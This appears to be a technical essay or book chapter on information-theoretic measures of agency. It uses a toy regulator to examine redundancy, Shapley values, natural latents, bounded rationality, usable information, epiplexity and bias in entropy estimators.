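The disagreement arises partly because reasonable requirements conflict. Williams and Beer required that the order of the sources not matter, that a single source's redundancy equal its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increase redundancy. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three sources, no measure can satisfy both these axioms and the identity axiom without producing negative terms.

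The regulator that acts at random illustrates the proof. Its disturbance, action and result are pairwise independent, but any two determine the third, so together they contain 2 bits. Let the three variables be the sources and their joint state the target. By the identity axiom, no two of the variables share any information, but each shares 1 bit with the other two taken together. These three separate bits exceed the total of 2, so another term must be $-1$ or lower.

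We also can't measure redundancy one feature at a time. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure satisfying Williams and Beer's axioms obeys a chain rule, in which the redundancy about two features equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other given the first. They condition on a feature by applying the measure to the distribution given each of the feature's values and averaging the results. In the example of light and food, suppose we start with whether the two sensors' readings match. Neither sensor alone provides any information about this, so the redundancy is zero. Once we know whether they match, either reading determines the other, so the sensors share 1 bit about what remains. If we start with the light instead, the redundancy is again zero, because the food sensor provides no information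 about the light. Once we know the light, the light sensor has nothing to add, so the redundancy about what remains is also zero. The total is therefore 1 bit in the first order and 0 in the second.

Different measures can also give very different results for the same data. In one example in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), several measures attribute all of each source's information to redundancy, two give zero redundancy, and one gives a negative amount. The number of terms to calculate also grows quickly, from four with two sources to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five.

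Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a redundancy measure by the properties that the application needs. With noisy data, for example, small changes in the estimated probabilities shouldn't cause large changes in the result. Many measures of agency don't require this choice because they treat the whole system as one variable. The regulator's sensors together carry 0.742 bits, however we divide that information between them. Researchers need a decomposition only to credit separate parts, or to divide a prediction between a system and its surroundings, as Krakauer and colleagues do. Even then, they can report bounds before choosing a measure. If no term is negative, the redundancy between the regulator's sensors is at least 0.320 bits, its value when synergy is zero, and at most 0.531 bits, the most that either sensor carries alone.

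### Removing one copy at a time

Interventions have their own problem with redundancy. Suppose the regulator stores each sensor reading in two registers and can act on either, switching to the other if one is faulty. Scrambling one register doesn't lower its success rate, so a test that scrambles the registers one at a time assigns each a value of zero. But scrambling both lowers the success rate from 90% to 50%.

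This example assumes that the device can detect which register is faulty. If it always read the first one, only scrambling that register would lower its success rate. A device that takes a majority vote of three registers doesn't need to detect the fault. Replacing any one register's contents with a coin toss leaves the success rate at 90%, replacing two lowers it to 70%, and replacing all three lowers it to 50%.

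*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) contains a similar example, in which several copies of a bit feed into a majority vote. Cutting the link from any single copy to the vote has no effect, so each link has a causal strength of zero, but all the links together have a strength of 1 bit. Harder and colleagues note that measures of causal information flow also work poorly when an effect has more causes than it needs.

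We can correct for redundancy by scrambling sets of variables as well as single ones. We also have to specify how we scramble each set. If we give two of the three registers the same random bit, they always outvote the third, and the success rate falls to 50%, compared with 70% when each gets a separate random bit.

Scrambling sets doesn't correct every measure. In *Quantifying causal influences*, if ten variables copy a fair coin toss, the links to them have a joint strength of 10 bits, so copying still increases the score. Synergy also causes double counting. For the regulator that acts at random, the link from $D$ to $X$ and the link from $A$ to $X$ each have a strength of 1 bit, but their joint strength is also 1 bit, so adding the separate strengths gives twice the joint strength. Measuring how much success a system loses seems safer, because extra copies can't make the total loss larger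 than the success it had.

The main obstacle is the number of sets to test. Twenty variables have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. Testing only single variables and pairs takes 210 experiments, but a reading stored in three interchangeable places would still look useless.

Biologists face the same problem when they disable genes or neurons. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats the parts of a system as players in a cooperative game, where the worth $v(S)$ of a set $S$ is the system's performance when only the parts in $S$ are intact. It then divides the credit using the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. We restore the $n$ parts one by one in some order, record how much each improves performance, and average over every order:

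$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{parts before } i \text{ and } i) - v(\text{parts before } i)\big].$$

With two interchangeable registers, whichever we restore first raises the success rate by 40 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 20 points. The three voting registers share the same 40 points, getting 13.3 each, so extra copies don't increase the total credit.

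Twenty parts can be arranged in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so researchers usually sample the orders. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* used 1,000 random orders for each source region and checked the results against those from 10,000. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applied the method to all of a network's neurons and connections.

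The Shapley value alone doesn't identify redundancy, though, because two parts that each contribute a separate 20 points would get the same scores as the two registers. Removing one part and keeping the other distinguishes the cases, because this loses 20 points if the contributions are separate and nothing if the parts are copies.

### Facts with many records

Redundancy can also help identify facts that many observers can check. This is the central idea of quantum Darwinism, a research programme that the physicist Wojciech Zurek started in order to explain how an objective world emerges from quantum physics. Measuring a quantum object directly can disturb it, but people usually learn about an object from its surroundings, such as the light it scatters. *Environment as a Witness* proposes using redundancy to test which properties are objective. If we flip a coin, trillions of scattered photons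 record which side is up, whether or not anyone looks. *Quantum Darwinism* points out that thousands of cameras could each catch a small share of these photons and produce the same picture.

*Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) gives the definition. Let $f_\delta$ be the fraction of the environment that one needs to learn all but a share $\delta$ of the information about the object. The redundancy is

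$$R_\delta = \frac{1}{f_\delta},$$

the number of separate fragments that each provide this much. For a typical random quantum state, the redundancy is only about 2, because an observer needs half of the environment.

We can count redundancy in the regulator's world in the same way. Suppose 1,000 sensors read the disturbance $D$, each with an independent error rate of 10%. Three sensors together carry 0.862 bits about $D$, and four carry 0.922. If we allow 10% of the information to be missing, four sensors are enough, so the sensors can be split into 250 sufficient groups and the redundancy is 250. Whether a particular sensor made a mistake is much less objective in this sense. An observer needs that sensor's reading as well as some others to find out, so no two separate groups can both reveal it.

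*Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy* (2010) objects that observers have to assume that the many records are copies of the same thing. Matching instrument readings suggest that they are but don't prove it, and in the quantum case observers can't demonstrate it without destroying the redundancy. The objection matters less for a simulated world, where the measurer has the complete record and can calculate what each fragment contains.

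### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add a second condition. They consider two observers who make the same predictions about some data but may explain them using different hidden variables, or latents. The question is when one observer can be sure that their latent is a function of the other's. Suppose both observers divide the data into the same two parts, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

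$$I(Y_1;Y_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid Y_1) = H(\Lambda \mid Y_2) = 0.$$

The first condition, mediation, requires the latent to explain all the correlation between the parts. The second, redundancy, requires that we can work out the latent from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both. We can estimate it from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no information about the motion in a distant region.

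Their main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose $\Lambda$ explains all the correlation between the parts, and we can calculate $\Lambda'$ from either part. Once we know $\Lambda$, the two results are independent, because the parts are. But the results are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. So $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

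It follows that two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, so two observers who each find one have found the same information, perhaps labeled differently. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent provides this guarantee, since the other observer could always use $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ itself as a latent.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$ to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the more common side in each batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, so the coin's bias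 determines that side to within about 0.12 bits.

The disturbance explains all the correlation between the readings of two of the regulator's sensors, but each reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the disturbance. The guarantee therefore holds only to within 0.938 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a variable with 1 bit of entropy. With two groups of four sensors, each group leaves 0.078 bits of uncertainty, and the guarantee holds to within 0.156 bits.

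A fact can have many records without being a natural latent. If both groups of sensors also recorded whether it was day or night, the disturbance would be just as redundant as before, but it would no longer explain all the correlation between them. The natural latent would be the disturbance together with whether it was day or night. Some data have no natural latent, because an exact one exists only if the parts become independent once we know something that each of them determines.

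The theory of the approximate case is unfinished. *Natural Latents*, a post that accompanies the paper, first announced a proof that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of latent exists, so does a latent that each part determines, but an update reports a fatal flaw in the proof. *calculating natural latents via resampling* describes how to compute latents from a joint distribution and applies the method to a normal distribution.

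### Choosing variables that observers share

Either idea could make the frame for measuring agency less arbitrary. A researcher could first search the record for variables that many separate fragments reveal, or for natural latents between distant regions, and use only these as possible targets for goals. Another researcher who made the same search would find the same variables up to relabelling, so the two researchers' scores would be easier to compare. Natural latents would also suit Wentworth's account of optimisation at a distance, in which only conserved information carries an action's effects far. If the rest of a system's state becomes thoroughly mixed over a long period, the conserved part is approximately a natural latent between the start and the end.

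Nobody appears to have built a measure of agency on either criterion. Recent proposals use other quantities. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) combines prediction with empowerment, and Hafez and colleagues use bi-predictability.

Such a measure would still depend on how we choose the parts. Quantum Darwinism requires dividing the environment into fragments, and the theorem about natural latents assumes that both observers divide the data into the same parts. Redundancy also isn't evidence of agency, since the temperature of a gas is highly redundant and a gas has no goals. And an agent's own memory may fail both tests. If the regulator keeps its reading in one sealed register, no outside fragment reveals whether the reading is wrong, even though the next action's success depends on it. Redundancy is therefore more useful for choosing the outcomes we measure a system against than for finding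 the internal states that control its behaviour.

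## Allowing for bounded computation

A system can hold information that it can't process in time to act on, and someone measuring the system can have a complete record of it without being able to work out what the record contains. These two limits need separate corrections. If we ignore the system's limit, we may mistake a lack of computing power for a lack of purpose. Ignoring our own limit may lead us to credit a system with information that nobody could find in it, or to overlook information that it uses all the time.

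### The price of a better decision

If an antelope compared every possible escape route before running, the predator would catch it. Ortega and Braun (2012) use this example in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* to introduce bounded rationality, in which an agent weighs the benefit of a better action against the computation needed to find it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) contains an earlier version of their theory.

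They describe a decision as a change from a default policy $p_0$, the probabilities with which the agent would act without deliberating, to a new policy $p$. The cost of making an event happen should depend only on its probability, rarer events should cost more, and the costs of successive steps should add up. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, so making an event of probability $q$ certain costs $-c\log_2 q$, where $c$ is the price of one bit. The agent then maximises

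$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - c\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)},$$

which is its expected utility minus the price of each bit by which it departs from the default. To solve this, let

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,2^{U(a)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p_0(a)\,2^{U(a)/c}.$$

Substituting $p^*$ turns the quantity to maximise into $c\log_2 Z - c\,D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $p^*$.

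Once the one-bit regulator has read its sensor, it can follow the reading, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or do the opposite, which succeeds with probability 0.1. Suppose that its default is to choose evenly between them, that a success is worth 1, and that each bit of divergence from the default subtracts 0.4. The best policy is then $2^{(0.9-0.1)/0.4} = 4$ times as likely to follow the sensor as to do the opposite, so it follows the sensor 80% of the time.

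| Price per bit | Follows sensor | Success rate | Bits used | Success rate minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.853 | 0.677 | 0.718 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.278 | 0.629 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 0.633 | 0.082 | 0.568 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 0.4, always following the sensor would give $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, no better than acting at random. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) compares the curve of best trade-offs between utility and uncertainty with the rate-distortion curve from communication theory. The rate-distortion curve gives the fewest bits needed to keep errors below a chosen level.

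MEG gives the device that follows its sensor 80% of the time the same 0.278 bits. We read that score as weak goal-directedness, but the device could be fully committed to its goal and doing as well as possible given the penalty on deliberation. MEG's model agents are the special case of Ortega and Braun's solution with a uniform default, and a penalty of 0.4 corresponds to a rationality $\beta$ of 1.73. A low $\beta$ can therefore reflect either weak motivation or a high penalty, and behaviour at a single penalty can't distinguish the two. An experimenter who can lower the penalty, for example by allowing more time, can check whether the success rate rises.

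The default matters as well. Suppose the regulator's default is to do the opposite of what its sensor indicates nine times in ten. At a price of 0.4, it will follow the sensor 31% of the time, which raises its success rate from 18% to 35%. It is clearly working towards success compared with its default, but it still seems to be aiming at failure compared with random action, and its signed MEG is $-0.11$ bits.

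A weakness of this theory is that departure from a default doesn't measure computing effort. Deciding whether White can force a win from a difficult chess position produces one bit but may take an enormous search, while copying a million bits takes very little computation. Ortega and Braun let the penalty per bit differ between physical devices, so one could also set a separate penalty for each task. But someone would have to measure these penalties, because the formula doesn't supply them.

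### The energy cost of learning and control

Ortega and Braun base their cost on a physical example. Confining a single gas molecule to one half of its box fixes one bit, namely which half it is in. This takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of work (about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature), where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of memory requires the same minimum work.

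Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use this minimum as a benchmark for agents. They propose two efficiencies. One is the number of new bits about its environment that an agent retains per joule. The other is empowerment per joule,

$$\eta = \sup_{p(a)} \frac{I(A;O)}{E[c(A)]},$$

where $c(A)$ is the energy that an action takes. If the agent keeps reusing the same memory and returns to the same statistical state after each episode, they expect learning and control to share one budget:

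$$\text{bits learned} + \text{bits of control} \lesssim \frac{Q}{kT\ln 2},$$

where $Q$ is the heat released. They derive the limit on learning from an existing theorem, but offer the combined budget only as a yardstick.

The one-bit regulator gains 0.531 bits of information per step, which corresponds to at least $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. However, its readings are 0 and 1 equally often, so the register that stores them holds a full bit of entropy. Simply erasing the register before the next reading takes $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, and nearly half of this energy goes to erasing the sensor's noise.

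These minimums apply only if we count the heat released by blanking the memory, even when that happens outside the agent. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that otherwise an agent can learn any number of bits while releasing almost no heat. The agent receives a register full of zeros from outside and xors each bit of the environment into a bit of the register, so that the register contains a copy of the environment. This operation is reversible, so in principle it can release as little heat as one likes if it runs slowly enough.

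Empowerment per joule has a similar loophole. Suppose acting takes one unit of energy, doing nothing takes none, and the system always senses which of the two happened. If it acts on half the steps, it sends 1 bit per step and uses an average of half a unit, which makes 2 bits per unit. If it acts on one step in a thousand, it sends only 0.0114 bits per step but uses an average of a thousandth of a unit, which makes 11.4 bits per unit. The ratio grows without limit as action becomes rarer. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend counting the total energy, including what the system draws when idle. If the system also draws one unit per step just by being on, the two ratios become 0.67 and 0.011.

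The worked example compares two language models of different sizes. The larger one needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves $4.5 \times 10^8$ bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated $4.4 \times 10^9$ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule, compared with a theoretical benchmark of $3.5 \times 10^{20}$. Doubling the length of the test text would double the gain per joule without any change in the models, so such numbers are useful for comparing systems on the same test but have little meaning on their own.

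### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because a reader who could compute anything would decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from them.

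Their alternative starts with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor $f$ takes an observation $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to every value of the target. The remaining uncertainty is the average number of bits that the best predictor in the family needs:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

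Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without an observation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family of predictors must include the option of ignoring the observation, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the regulator, the action $A$ and the result $X$ together carry 1 bit about the disturbance, since $D = A \oplus X$. But suppose our reader can only use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. No weighted sum can make $X$ reverse the meaning of $A$, so the best predictor relies on $A$ alone and extracts 0.531 bits. If somebody first computes $A \oplus X$ and gives the reader the answer, the usable information rises to the full bit. (The push-button lamp's G-autonomy was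 zero for the same reason.)

So processing can increase usable information but never mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds for mutual information. I think this is the better description. But the inequality also limits how much information the inside of a system can share with its surroundings, and that limit doesn't apply to usable information. For example, everything the brain learns about a face from the retina is already in the retina, but in a form that is much harder to read.

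Usable information is also asymmetric. A predictor that runs in a reasonable time can easily compute the product of two large primes, but recovering the primes from the product is apparently very hard. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this asymmetry to compare the internal representations of learning systems, and notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in a form too nonlinear for a given predictor to use.

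### Epiplexity

Usable information requires a target, such as the disturbance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much there is to learn from some data when nobody has chosen a target. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the data and finish within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{|P| + E[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}.$$

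The length of this program in bits, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find. The second term, $H_T(X) = E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. For 1,000 results of the one-bit regulator, a very short program that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 leaves 469 bits of entropy. For 1,000 results of a device that acts at random, the entropy is 1,000 bits, and the epiplexity is almost zero in both cases.

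The difference from Shannon's measure is largest for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no test can distinguish from coin tosses in a reasonable time. Mathematicians haven't proved that they exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. If the seed has $k$ bits and the output has $n$, the output's Shannon entropy is at most $k$. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly $n$ and its epiplexity is nearly constant. For a bounded observer, the output of this deterministic program therefore contains more information than the seed, and all of the increase is noise.

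They estimate these quantities using neural networks in place of all possible programs. The simpler method trains a network on the data and adds up how far its prediction error at each step exceeds its final error. The total is small for pure noise, where the error never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls at once. It is large when the error falls steadily over a long period. A more rigorous method, which encodes a second network that learns from the first, takes two to ten times as long.

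In one experiment, networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps from its random starting state. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, so the entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, which has gliders and which Lizier and Prokopenko studied, the networks kept improving during training, and the epiplexity was high.

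These estimates depend heavily on the use of networks. A program of a few lines can apply rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times with only 3,072 cell updates. By the definition, an observer with time to run it would find almost no entropy, as with rule 54. The experiment measured what this kind of network could learn by training, and another learner might divide the same data differently between structure and noise.

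The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second format had both higher entropy and higher epiplexity, except when the networks had little computing power. Shannon's measure gives the same total in either order.

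Epiplexity can help measure agency by separating behaviour that only looks complicated from behaviour with a pattern that someone could learn. It doesn't measure agency itself, because Rule 54 has high epiplexity without pursuing anything, while a perfect regulator produces an endless row of zeros, which has none.

### A regulator that knows the seed

Suppose a cipher generates the disturbances that the regulator must cancel. At each step, the cipher encrypts the step number with a random 128-bit seed as the key, and the first bit of the output is the disturbance. The regulator has no sensor, but it has the seed in memory and can run the cipher. It computes each disturbance in advance, cancels it, and succeeds on all one million steps.

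The table shows how much information different methods find between the memory and the disturbances, assuming that the cipher is secure.

| Method | Bits |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, memory and one disturbance | 1 |
| Mutual information, memory and all million disturbances | 128 |
| Comparing single memory bits with single disturbances | about 0 |
| Usable information from memory to all disturbances, for predictors that can run the cipher | about 1,000,000 |
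| Usable information from all disturbances to memory, for the same predictors | about 0 |

Mutual information is as high as it could be, since the seed determines every disturbance and the disturbances contain only 128 bits. But a measurer who doesn't know the cipher is very unlikely to find those bits. Each disturbance depends on the whole seed in a complicated way, so no single bit of memory reveals anything about it. Counting how often each seed occurs with each disturbance doesn't work either, because there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ seeds and the measurer will never see the same one twice. Training a network would probably fail, as it did for rule 30.

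The fourth row exceeds the second because usable information is measured from a different baseline. A bounded predictor needs a full bit for every disturbance without the seed and none with it, so 128 bits of memory can provide a million bits of usable information. Usable information can thus exceed mutual information, and a measurer who treats it as a lower bound can be badly wrong.

Although the information is hard to find in the memory, anyone can still see that the regulator works. The result is 0 on every step, while a device without the seed would succeed half the time. The action also matches the disturbance on every step, so comparing the two columns gives 1 bit per step.

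We can find where a regulator stores the information it uses, without decoding that information, by scrambling its memory. If we exchange the memories of regulators with different seeds, their success rate falls from 100% to 50%, so the memory must contain something they need. If we replace one bit of the seed with a coin toss, the seed is still right half the time, and the average success rate is 75%. Replacing ten bits lowers it to 50.05%. The regulator needs nearly the whole seed to get any benefit, which is an extreme case of synergy.

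The regulator's success rate alone wouldn't show how it works, since a device with a perfect sensor would succeed just as often. We can distinguish the two by reversing one disturbance by hand. The device with the sensor will cancel the reversed disturbance, but the regulator, which relies on its seed, will fail on that step. A measurer with bounded computation should therefore start from success rates and interventions, and treat a low estimate of the information in a system's memory as weak evidence that the information is absent.

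### Measures that nobody can compute

Several measures of agency use Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that prints $x$. Kosoy's measure uses it to penalise complicated goals. No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

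One can still approach the true value from above by running more and more programs and noting the shortest that has printed $x$ so far. But a shorter program that is still running might print $x$ later, and Abrahão and Zenil (2021) explain in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* that there is no general way to decide how close an estimate is. Proof doesn't help much either, because any formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string's complexity is higher. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem for this result and report that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

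The value also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all complexities by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a very long string. For the one-bit regulator, whose whole rule is "copy the sensor", the shift can be larger than the quantity we want to measure.

If we consider only programs that finish within a time limit, we can compute the answer by trying them all. This is feasible only for very short programs, since there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits. The answer also depends on the limit, because a string with a short but slow program looks complex until the limit is long enough for that program to finish. Abrahão and Zenil warn that any method with bounded resources gives distorted values in general. For example, joining the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on produces a string in which all short blocks of the same length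 occur equally often in the long run. A method that counts blocks therefore finds a full bit per digit, although a few lines of code print the whole string.

Even with a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity can be low for a string that looks random to a bounded observer. The cipher and its seed form a short, fast program that generates the million disturbances, so their time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is little more than 128 bits. An observer without the seed has no feasible way to find that program. Epiplexity avoids this problem because it is defined over all the strings that the generator might have produced. A single program has to predict them without the seed, so they count as random. The drawback is that the result describes a source of data rather than a single string.

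### Irreducibility is not agency

A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to run it or simulate it step by step. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims that this irreducibility makes agency possible. On this account, an autonomous system must be able to carry out any computation, so there are questions about its future that no general method can answer. Outsiders therefore can't fully predict the system, and its actions originate within it.

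The first step of the argument is close to circular. Azadi defines a system as autonomous if, together with its environment, it can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The theorem that autonomous systems can carry out any computation therefore adds little to the definition. The definition also requires a potentially infinite environment to serve as the computer's memory, so strictly speaking no system in a finite world is autonomous.

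The formal definition of irreducibility is also too strict. It requires that the Kolmogorov complexity of a process's output, given its input, be at least about as large as the number of steps the process takes. But running the process on the input produces the output, so this complexity can't exceed the length of the process's program by more than a constant. The number of steps can be vastly larger. Rule 30 takes millions of steps to reach a distant state, but its program has only a few lines. The definition therefore excludes nearly all long computations, including Azadi's own examples.

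Informally, a system is irreducible if there is no shortcut for predicting what it will do. As far as anyone knows, many systems without goals are irreducible in this sense. Mathematicians know of no general shortcut for rule 30, and secure ciphers are designed to be unpredictable. Neither maintains itself or works towards anything, so irreducibility is not enough for agency. Azadi also requires a goal and growing information about the environment, and one could read the claim as saying only that irreducibility is necessary.

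That weaker claim doesn't fit the clear cases well. Yudkowsky's drive to the airport suggests that agency often makes the outcome easier to predict. The regulator with the seed also shows that unpredictability depends little on the system itself. Its actions look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have the seed. If we replace the cipher with a rule that alternates between 0 and 1, the actions become perfectly predictable, but the device still does the same job in the same way.

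Unpredictability also depends on the observer. Abrahão and Zenil call a system's behaviour emergent if it contains information that an observer can't derive, and they show that this varies with the observer's formal theory. They also construct systems whose information grows so fast that every theory eventually fails to derive it. One of their examples is a model of evolution, and another is a growing network, which there is no more reason to call an agent than rule 30.

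### What an embedded observer can learn

Physics can limit even an observer with unlimited computing power. In *The View from Within*, Gonda and colleagues study a world of classical particles that each have a position and a momentum and follow deterministic, mostly reversible laws. An observer is a group of these particles, and part or all of its state serves as its record.

What an observer can learn depends on how much it already knows about the state of its measuring apparatus. The table gives the results for an observer whose entire state serves as its record.

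| Prior information about the apparatus | Object's past state | Object's future state | Both, by repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | everything | nothing | nothing |
| Partial | everything | everything | at most half |
| Complete | everything | everything | everything |

A measurement is repeatable if doing it again gives the same answer. With partial prior information, repeatable measurements can reveal at most half of the object's variables, for example every particle's position but none of the momenta. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though the model is not quantum. The observer's ignorance of itself can't be the cause, because its record includes its whole state.

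The first column gives the observer less than it appears to. An observer can learn everything about an object's past state by swapping states with it. The observer then has an exact copy of the object's old state, but the object has taken on the observer's old state, so a second measurement would give a result unrelated to the first.

The first row contains zeros because, under these laws, an object and apparatus that could start in any combination of states can also end in any combination, so the final state of one provides no information about the final state of the other. The regulator's sensor would have the same problem if it replaced the contents of its register with the xor of those contents and the disturbance. A register that starts at 0 would end up with a copy of the disturbance, but if its old contents were an unknown coin toss, the new contents would carry no information about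 the disturbance. An observer therefore needs a known starting state in order to learn, and this state is a resource much like the blank memory that Takahashi and Hayashi insist on counting.

In such a world, the limits cap the information that any measure could attribute to a system inside it. They also apply to a measurer inside the same world, but not to someone who reads the complete record of a simulation from outside. However, Gonda and colleagues state that their model doesn't cover choosing which measurement to make or using the result for a purpose, so an observer in it can know everything about an object's past and still have no way to act on that knowledge.

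## Estimating the measures from data and comparing them

So far, we have calculated the regulator's scores from known probabilities. For a real system, we have only a finite record, and the score also depends on how we collect the record and estimate the probabilities from it. A careful measurement takes six steps:

1. Write down the frame (the variables, boundary, time step, time horizon and baseline) before looking at any scores.
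2. Choose how much history to condition on, given the length of the record.
3. Choose an estimator, and try it on simulated data with a known answer and the same number of samples.
4. Run the same calculation on control systems.
5. Repeat it in similar frames.
6. Report the score with an interval, the frame and the controls' scores.

The choice of time step alone can reverse a result. The clock that switches between 0 and 1 at every step has an autonomy $A^*$ of 1 bit. If we record it only at every second step, it always shows the same value, and $A^*$ is zero. Recording too often causes the opposite error. The one-bit regulator has no memory, but if we record its state ten times per step, most recorded states repeat the previous one, and $A^*$ rises from 0 to 0.714 bits.

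### Counting, and its bias

The simplest estimator, called the plug-in estimator, counts how often each combination of values occurs, treats the frequencies as probabilities and puts them into the formula. The frequencies are right on average, but the mutual information calculated from them is too high. In a finite sample, some combinations occur unusually often by chance, and the formula counts these accidents as a relationship. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average error for variables with $a$ and $b$ possible values and $N$ independent samples. In bits, it is about

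$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}.$$

Two unrelated variables with 20 values each appear to share about 0.26 bits of information after 1,000 samples. For two one-bit variables, the error from the same number of samples is only 0.0007 bits.

Bâ's corrected estimator subtracts this amount, but the formula is approximate. The two 20-valued variables have 400 combinations, so each occurs 2.5 times on average. If the combinations are equally likely, the exact average error is 0.29 bits, and the correction leaves 0.03 bits of false information. The older Miller–Madow correction, described in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), counts only the values that occur. It would subtract about 0.24 bits here, because about 33 combinations never occur. According to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), neither plug-in entropy nor the Miller–Madow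 correction is reliable in the worst case unless the samples greatly outnumber the possible states.

We can estimate the error without a formula by putting one variable's values in random order and recalculating. Shuffling destroys any real relationship but keeps the frequency of each value. Shuffled records of the two 20-valued variables also give about 0.29 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits across shuffles. An original estimate of 0.30 bits is therefore no evidence of a relationship, but 0.50 bits would be.

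Ordinary shuffling and Bâ's formula both assume that successive samples are independent, but an agent's successive states rarely are. Suppose two unrelated lamps each have a 1% chance of switching at every step. Over 1,000 steps, each switches only about ten times, so long stretches of their records coincide by chance. The average error is roughly 0.04 bits, about 50 times what the formula gives. Shuffling single steps would miss this error because it breaks up the long stretches. We can preserve them by sliding one lamp's record by a random number of steps and wrapping the end around to the start. But sliding doesn't work when the regulator's disturbance alternates between 0 and 1, because the two records stay related after any shift. A safer method is to make many runs with random starting points, pair the system's record from each run with the surroundings' record from another, and pool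 the pairs.

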